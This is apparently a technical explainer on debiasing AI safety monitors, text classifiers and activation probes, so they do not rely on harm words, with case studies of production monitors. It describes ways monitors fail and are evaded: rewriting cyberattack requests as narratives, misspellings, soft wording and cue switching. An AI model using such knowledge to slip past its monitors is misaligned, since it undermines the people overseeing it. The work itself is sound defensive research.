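A text monitor should be able to represent the word "bomb", since it often needs that word to understand the request. A developer who never retrains the monitor or changes its threshold may have little reason to care whether a new classifier could find harm words in the monitor's internal representations. Problems are more likely after such changes.

Further fine-tuning is one such change. When developers update a monitor to cover new attacks, the new data may link harm words to harm again. Experiments by Orgad's and Jin's teams suggest that developers should repeat the debiasing with each update.

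Debiasing an activation probe during training doesn't change the activations, so every new probe needs its own debiasing. Orgad and colleagues kept RoBERTa frozen and trained only the last layer on balanced data, which lowered the gender gap to 0.15. But a last layer trained on the original data would still have had access to the same biased information. Erasure protects new probes better if they all read the edited activations.

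A monitor that discounts the cue can still fail on new wording. In the subtraction example, suppose a misspelled harm word fully raises the first coordinate but moves the second only halfway, from −1 to 0. The score for a harmless-looking request then rises from −1 to 0, which is the decision threshold. A test with only correctly spelled words would not reveal this failure.

A cue that changes no verdicts at one threshold can change them at another. Suppose a monitor scores harmful requests 3 and harmless ones −3, and adds 0.5 if the request contains a harm word. With a threshold of 0, the harm word changes no verdicts. If the developer raises the threshold to 3.2, the monitor catches only harmful requests that contain a harm word. Tests should therefore measure changes in the score as well as the verdict.

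### Switching to another cue

Even when debiasing stops a model from relying on one cue, the model may rely more on another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built datasets with two known shortcuts and debiased BERT against only one of them. The table shows the results for product of experts on three tasks. Agreement is how often the model's prediction matches the label suggested by the cue, and 50% means the cue has no influence.

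| Task | Agreement with targeted cue | Agreement with other cue | Accuracy without either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers of two sequences | 99% → 50% | 53% → 60% | 95% → 94% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 90% → 50% | 75% → 100% | 68% → 70% |
| Check whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 98% → 50% | 69% → 99% | 50% → 50% |

The targeted cue lost its influence in every task. On the easiest task, where the model had learned the real rule, the other cue gained little influence. On divisibility, which the model never learned, it switched almost entirely to the other cue. These datasets are artificial, but the result suggests that a monitor trained to ignore harm words could come to rely on sentence form, especially for kinds of harm it hasn't learned to recognize well.

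Social biases can shift in a similar way. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four debiasing techniques on ten language models and found that reducing one bias can make others worse.

### A sequence of tests

A developer can start by adding or replacing harm words without changing what the user is asking for, then comparing scores at the threshold used in deployment. Unrelated insertions of similar length serve as a control, as in the study of refusal phrases. If the verdict changes in none of 300 independent pairs, the true rate of change is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This test won't work for words that the request's meaning depends on, such as "bomb" in a request for bomb-making instructions.

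The next step is to fit new classifiers to the frozen representation. A linear classifier and a small neural network should each be trained to predict the cue, using data in which the cue is balanced within each label. Comparing their compression with that of the same classifiers fitted to an undebiased monitor shows whether debiasing made the cue easier or harder to extract. Another classifier should be trained to predict harm from the original, unbalanced data. If its scores respond strongly to harm words, the shortcut can easily return.

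Intervening on the representation then tests whether the monitor uses the cue. For a linear probe with weights w, if adding a harm word changes the activations by Δa, the score changes by w · Δa. For a text monitor, the developer can delete the cue's directions at a given layer, refit the cue classifier to check that they are gone, and see whether verdicts change more than they do after deleting the same number of random directions. If harm words start to raise the score after a partial deletion, the monitor may have been discounting them. Unchanged verdicts after a complete linear deletion suggest that the monitor doesn't need a linear trace of the cue at that layer, though it could still use a nonlinear one.

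Finally, the developer should test both the debiased monitor and an undebiased one on harmful and harmless requests from a source not used in training, debiasing or setting the threshold. If both perform badly, the new requests may be harder or labeled under a different safety policy. If the debiased monitor performs worse than the undebiased one, even though changing harm words still doesn't affect its scores, it may have switched to another cue.

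## Which methods carry over to text monitors and which to activation probes?

Methods that change or reweight the training examples work for both kinds of monitor. Methods that change the representation work only for text monitors, because training a probe leaves the activations unchanged. Teams at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection AI have described monitors built for real traffic, but none mentions a debiasing objective. These monitors rely mainly on varied training data, careful pooling or labelling and, in two cases, a second monitor that checks the first.

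### What a fixed representation allows

Suppose adding a harm word moves the activations by a vector Δ, and changing the intent from harmless to harmful moves them by a vector m. The score of a probe with weights w then changes by w · Δ for the word and w · m for the intent. The probe ignores the word only if w · Δ = 0.

How much of the intent signal the probe loses depends on the angle between Δ and m. If the activations are equally noisy in every direction, the probe can keep a share of the signal equal to the sine of that angle, which is 87% at 60° and 34% at 20°. Fine-tuning a text monitor can widen the angle, but training a probe can't.

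For a linear probe, many debiasing methods amount to weighting the training examples. Balancing, group DRO, Just Train Twice and debiased focal loss do this explicitly, and product of experts does it implicitly. If s is the probe's score and c is the bias-only model's, an example with activations a and label y contributes (σ(s + c) − y)a to the product-of-experts gradient, compared with (σ(s) − y)a in ordinary training. The factors multiplying a always have the same sign, so their ratio is a positive weight, and ordinary training with those weights would produce the same probe. A developer who can already balance the data for the cue therefore has little reason to try all five methods.

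Other methods limit the directions a probe can use. Erasure removes some directions, component selection keeps only a few, and whitening changes how much the penalty on large weights discourages each one. Consistency training has a similar effect on a linear probe. If two paraphrases have activations a and a′, their scores differ by w · (a − a′), where w is the probe's weight vector. Penalising the square of that difference discourages the probe from using directions along which paraphrases differ.

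A probe can use a different set of directions if it is trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that, when detecting personal information, probes trained on these features generalized from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. McKenzie and colleagues avoided these features because other studies had questioned their reliability for monitoring.

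IRM can still be useful for probes because it is designed to find a direction whose scores need the same scaling in every source. But the theorem that IRM needs more environments than cue dimensions assumes linear features and a linear classifier, so it applies more directly to probes than to text monitors.

Two methods carry over poorly to activation probes. Gradient reversal works by changing a learned representation, and a probe has none to change unless the developer adds a learned projection. Switching off attention heads and neurons, as Feng and colleagues did in guard models, would alter the watched model's answers to users. Running a second copy of the model with those parts switched off would avoid this but would give up the probe's compute savings.

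A third design falls between text monitors and activation probes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Anthropic reused most of the watched model's computation and fine-tuned only its final layers as a detector. This detector outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the watched model's size, while linear probes matched classifiers about 2% of that model's size. The retrained layers could in principle learn to separate wording from intent, so adversarial removal and similar methods could be applied to them.

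### When the watched model misreads soft wording

A probe can inherit the watched model's mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that humour sometimes lowered their probe's score on high-stakes requests, and they suggest that the watched model may have misread the intent. Other errors came from the probe itself. In one request, it treated "jammer" as high-stakes but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the request as low-stakes.

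Retraining can correct an inherited error only if the activations contain the information needed. Suppose the coordinate that a probe reads as harm has these values:

| Request | Harm coordinate | Softness coordinate | Harm + 2 × softness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blunt | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmful, soft | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless, blunt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless, soft | −1 | 1 | 1 |

No threshold on the harm coordinate separates the two classes, but a probe that also uses the softness coordinate can separate them perfectly. To learn to do so, the probe needs both soft and blunt training examples in each class. If the activations had no softness coordinate, every probe would give the soft harmful request and the blunt harmless one the same score.

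Some evidence suggests that models represent intent separately from wording. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a linear probe identified the kind of reply a user wanted much better than a word-count baseline did, on phrasings left out of training. The test used 120 examples and a 3-billion-parameter model, and none of the intents involved harm.

A probe can miss many attacks that the model it monitors identifies when asked directly. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite cyberattack requests as narratives. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks but 42.5% of the narratives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the probe was monitoring, missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 20.7% of the narratives when asked to classify the requests.

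Different thresholds may explain much of that gap. Flash flagged 14.1% of short hard negatives and the probe flagged 6.7%. The same kind of probe with its scores pooled differently missed 23.0% of the narratives and flagged 12.8% of the hard negatives, close to Flash on both.

If the activations lack the necessary information, a developer can change the input, for example by adding an instruction to classify the text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, recommend these prompted probes when some extra computation is acceptable. Alternatively, the developer can add a text monitor, which has its own representation of the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores correlated less with a text monitor's scores than two text monitors' scores did with each other.

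### The methods compared

In the table, "direct" means researchers tested the method on a safety monitor, "related" means they tested it on another task, and "theory" means the entry is an inference from how the method works.

| Method | What it needs | Text monitors | Activation probes | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, group DRO | Cue labels | Direct: dialects, one small test. Related: toxic comments | Related: last layers of image and text classifiers | Leaves unlabelled cues in place |
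| IRM | Environments where the cue's strength differs | Related: toxic comments | Theory | Too few environments |
| Adversarial removal | Cue labels | Related: tweets, language inference | Theory: needs a learned projection | A new classifier recovers the cue |
| Linear erasure | Cue labels, balanced data | Related: biographies, language inference | Related: images | Can make harm words count as signs of safety |
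| Switching off components | Examples of the guard's mistakes | Direct: refusal phrases | Theory: would alter the watched model | More false alarms in some guards |
| Rewrites under both labels | Harmful and harmless rewrites | Direct: directness | Direct: typos. Related: images | Rewriting adds new cues |
| Consistency training | Paraphrases | Direct: responses | Theory | Consistent but wrong verdicts |
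| Product of experts and variants | A bias-only model | Related: toxic tweets, fact checking | Related: frozen image features | The bias-only model also learns meaning |
| Just Train Twice | Cue labels for validation data | Related: toxic comments | Theory | Gives more weight to labelling errors |
| Segment coherence | Conversations with harm labels | No test | Direct: biology, chemistry | Technical terms that recur throughout |
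| Whitening | Nothing extra | No test | Related: images, language inference | Cues with low variance |
| Component selection | A language model's ratings, or target labels | No test | Related: deception | Ratings miss useful components |
| Prompted probes | A description of harm | Not applicable | Direct, but not on misleading vocabulary | Gains vary between models |

Rewriting is the only method that has been tested directly on both text monitors and activation probes, although the probe test covered typing errors rather than harm words or directness. In a related test on images, *SafetyPairs* (2025) edited unsafe images to change only the features that made them unsafe. Linear probes trained with these pairs did better than probes trained on unpaired images, with 2 to 32 images per class.

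### What production teams do

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on ordinary traffic, attacks and hard negatives labelled by security experts, and synthetic conversations, some of which turned malicious. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of very long attacks and flagged 1.2% of very long ordinary prompts, though it was trained only on short prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts had a similar overall error, but its training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

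The probe's false alarms rose as harmless text became more like an attack. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The team accepted this trade-off by giving hard negatives little weight when it chose the threshold. In tests, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

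Anthropic trained Constitutional Classifiers++ on synthetic conversations based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads every layer of the model it monitors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text monitors did. The second stage reduces the effect of this error but doesn't remove it, because the final score is 55% probe and 45% text monitor. If a technical term adds 2 to the probe's score, it adds 1.1 to the final score even if the text monitor's score doesn't change.

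*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Iris, a small recurrent network that reads the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam. A language model divided the training conversations into about a million chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. The loss gives equal weight to harmful and harmless chunks, and to users' requests and the model's assistance. This weighting is a form of group balancing, but the groups don't depend on any cue.

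Chunk labels may also weaken lexical shortcuts. A "harmful" label on a whole conversation also covers its harmless technical passages, so their vocabulary becomes a sign of harm. With chunk labels, the same vocabulary appears in both harmful and harmless examples.

Alfano and colleagues compared chunk labels with conversation labels using the same network. They measured AUROC only at false-positive rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For finding harmful requests, the network scored 0.90 with chunk labels and 0.64 with conversation labels. For deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, it did slightly better with conversation labels (0.96 against 0.95).

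Iris still seems to react to context. At one setting, it flagged 21% of chunks labeled harmless in harmful conversations but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. Some of these flags were probably correct, since the team found that many of the chunks looked harmful despite their labels.

Varied training data improved Iris's results considerably. When the team trained it only on data from their own synthetic attack campaign, Iris scored 0.70 on conversations from deployment and outside vendors. Replacing part of that data with examples from those sources raised the score to 0.84 and lowered the score on campaign conversations by less than 0.01.

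### Setting the threshold again

Debiasing changes the scale of a monitor's scores, so an old threshold may no longer work. In the toy data, a request with a harm word and a harmful-looking meaning scores 2.20 + 1.39 = 3.59 with the pooled classifier, but only 1.39 with a classifier that uses meaning alone. With a threshold of 3, the pooled classifier would flag this request, while the meaning-only classifier would never flag any request.

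The new threshold should be set using real traffic, because false-alarm rates vary widely between sources. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds so that Iris flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, then kept the thresholds fixed.

| Harmless test data | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.6% |
| Synthetic campaign | 2.5% |
| Single security requests | 5.7% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
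| Security conversations from the vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Agent conversations from the vendor Gray Swan | 19.3% |

The last figure has a standard error of almost 9 points, but the others already differ by a factor of 17.

A monitor can flag few conversations overall but a much higher share in one field. If biology makes up 1% of traffic, a monitor that flags 0.05% of all conversations could be flagging as many as 5% of those about biology. A developer therefore needs a separate sample from each technical field. Each sample must be large, because a threshold that flags 0.1% of 10,000 harmless conversations is based on only ten of them.

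### When the watched model changes

A text monitor can keep running when the developer updates the watched model, but a probe may no longer fit the model's activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, then updated the models without changing the probes. After quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, 1.9% of probes lost 0.05 or more of AUROC. The share was 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and 54% after LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model.

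The damage again looked small when measured by AUROC. Across all updates, probes that detect harmful requests lost a median of 0.024 AUROC but 10 percentage points of recall at 1% FPR. The updated activations usually still contained the information these probes needed, since new probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70, and all 111 probes that needed repair met this criterion. Their recall at a strict threshold may still be well below its old level.

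A repaired probe may also lose its debiasing. If a harm word moves the new model's activations by Δ′, it changes the repaired probe's score by w · AΔ′, which is zero only if the map A is accurate in that direction. A team that has kept its balanced training data can refit the probe instead, which takes little more compute than running the data through the new model.

### A biology monitor that flags researchers

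Suppose a developer screens for biological misuse with a linear probe followed by a fine-tuned text monitor, and researchers complain that the system blocks their work. The team has 3,000 red-team attacks, 20,000 synthetic conversations with one label each, a large sample of ordinary traffic, and 300 blocked conversations that biologists have judged harmless.

The team should first check the labeling rules. If those rules count routine virology as harmful, the monitor was trained to flag it, and debiasing is the wrong fix.

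Next, the retrained monitor needs testing on a random sample of biology traffic. The 300 blocked conversations are not a fair test because the old monitor flagged all of them. Almost any retrained monitor will flag fewer, even if it raises just as many false alarms elsewhere. The attacks in the test should come from red-teamers whose work never entered training, as in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

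The team can find the cues by training a word-count classifier and looking at its largest weights. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a tool that expresses a text classifier's shortcuts as readable rules, which can then serve as group labels.

The team should add new data before trying new training objectives, because new data can improve both monitors. Most of the blocked conversations can go into training as harmless examples, but if they are the only addition, the monitors could learn to associate a researcher's style with safety. To prevent this, the team should also write attacks in that style. It should also relabel long conversations chunk by chunk.

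It should then count which words appear in only one text of each harmful and harmless pair. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes such counts for pairs written from a pool of 183,660 requests. "Never" appeared only in the harmful text in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless text. "Own" had the opposite imbalance, by 14,815 pairs.

Training on extra harmless text can also narrow a shortcut without removing it. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compares two defences against prompt injection on harmless text containing words such as "override". StruQ refused about 70% of this text regardless of context. SecAlign, whose training included harmless security documents, refused 3–7% in general contexts but 45–65% in security contexts. The equivalent check for the biology monitor is to put alarming words in real laboratory questions as well as crossword clues.

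The team can now refit the probe. The first objective to try is averaging the eight highest-scoring windows, which has already worked on biology conversations. If the groups are unequal in size, weighting them is probably better than discarding harmless data. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found that when positive examples were scarce, using many negatives worked better on average than balancing the classes, though their tasks were spam and honesty detection.

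If the refitted probe still flags researchers at a new threshold, the team should train another probe and a word-count classifier on half of the matched conversations and test both on the rest. If the probe does no better than the word-count classifier, the activations may not contain a usable distinction. The team could then try other layers or an added instruction, but may have to rely on the text monitor for the decision. If the probe does clearly better, the activations do contain a usable distinction, and the team could next try erasure fitted on balanced data, which takes little compute.

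The team can fine-tune the text monitor on the same data, adding the distillation penalty that Karne used to limit false positives on alarming words. Product of experts is a lower priority because it has no published test on a modern guard. IRM is the lowest priority because it would require several data sources that each contain both harmful and harmless biology.
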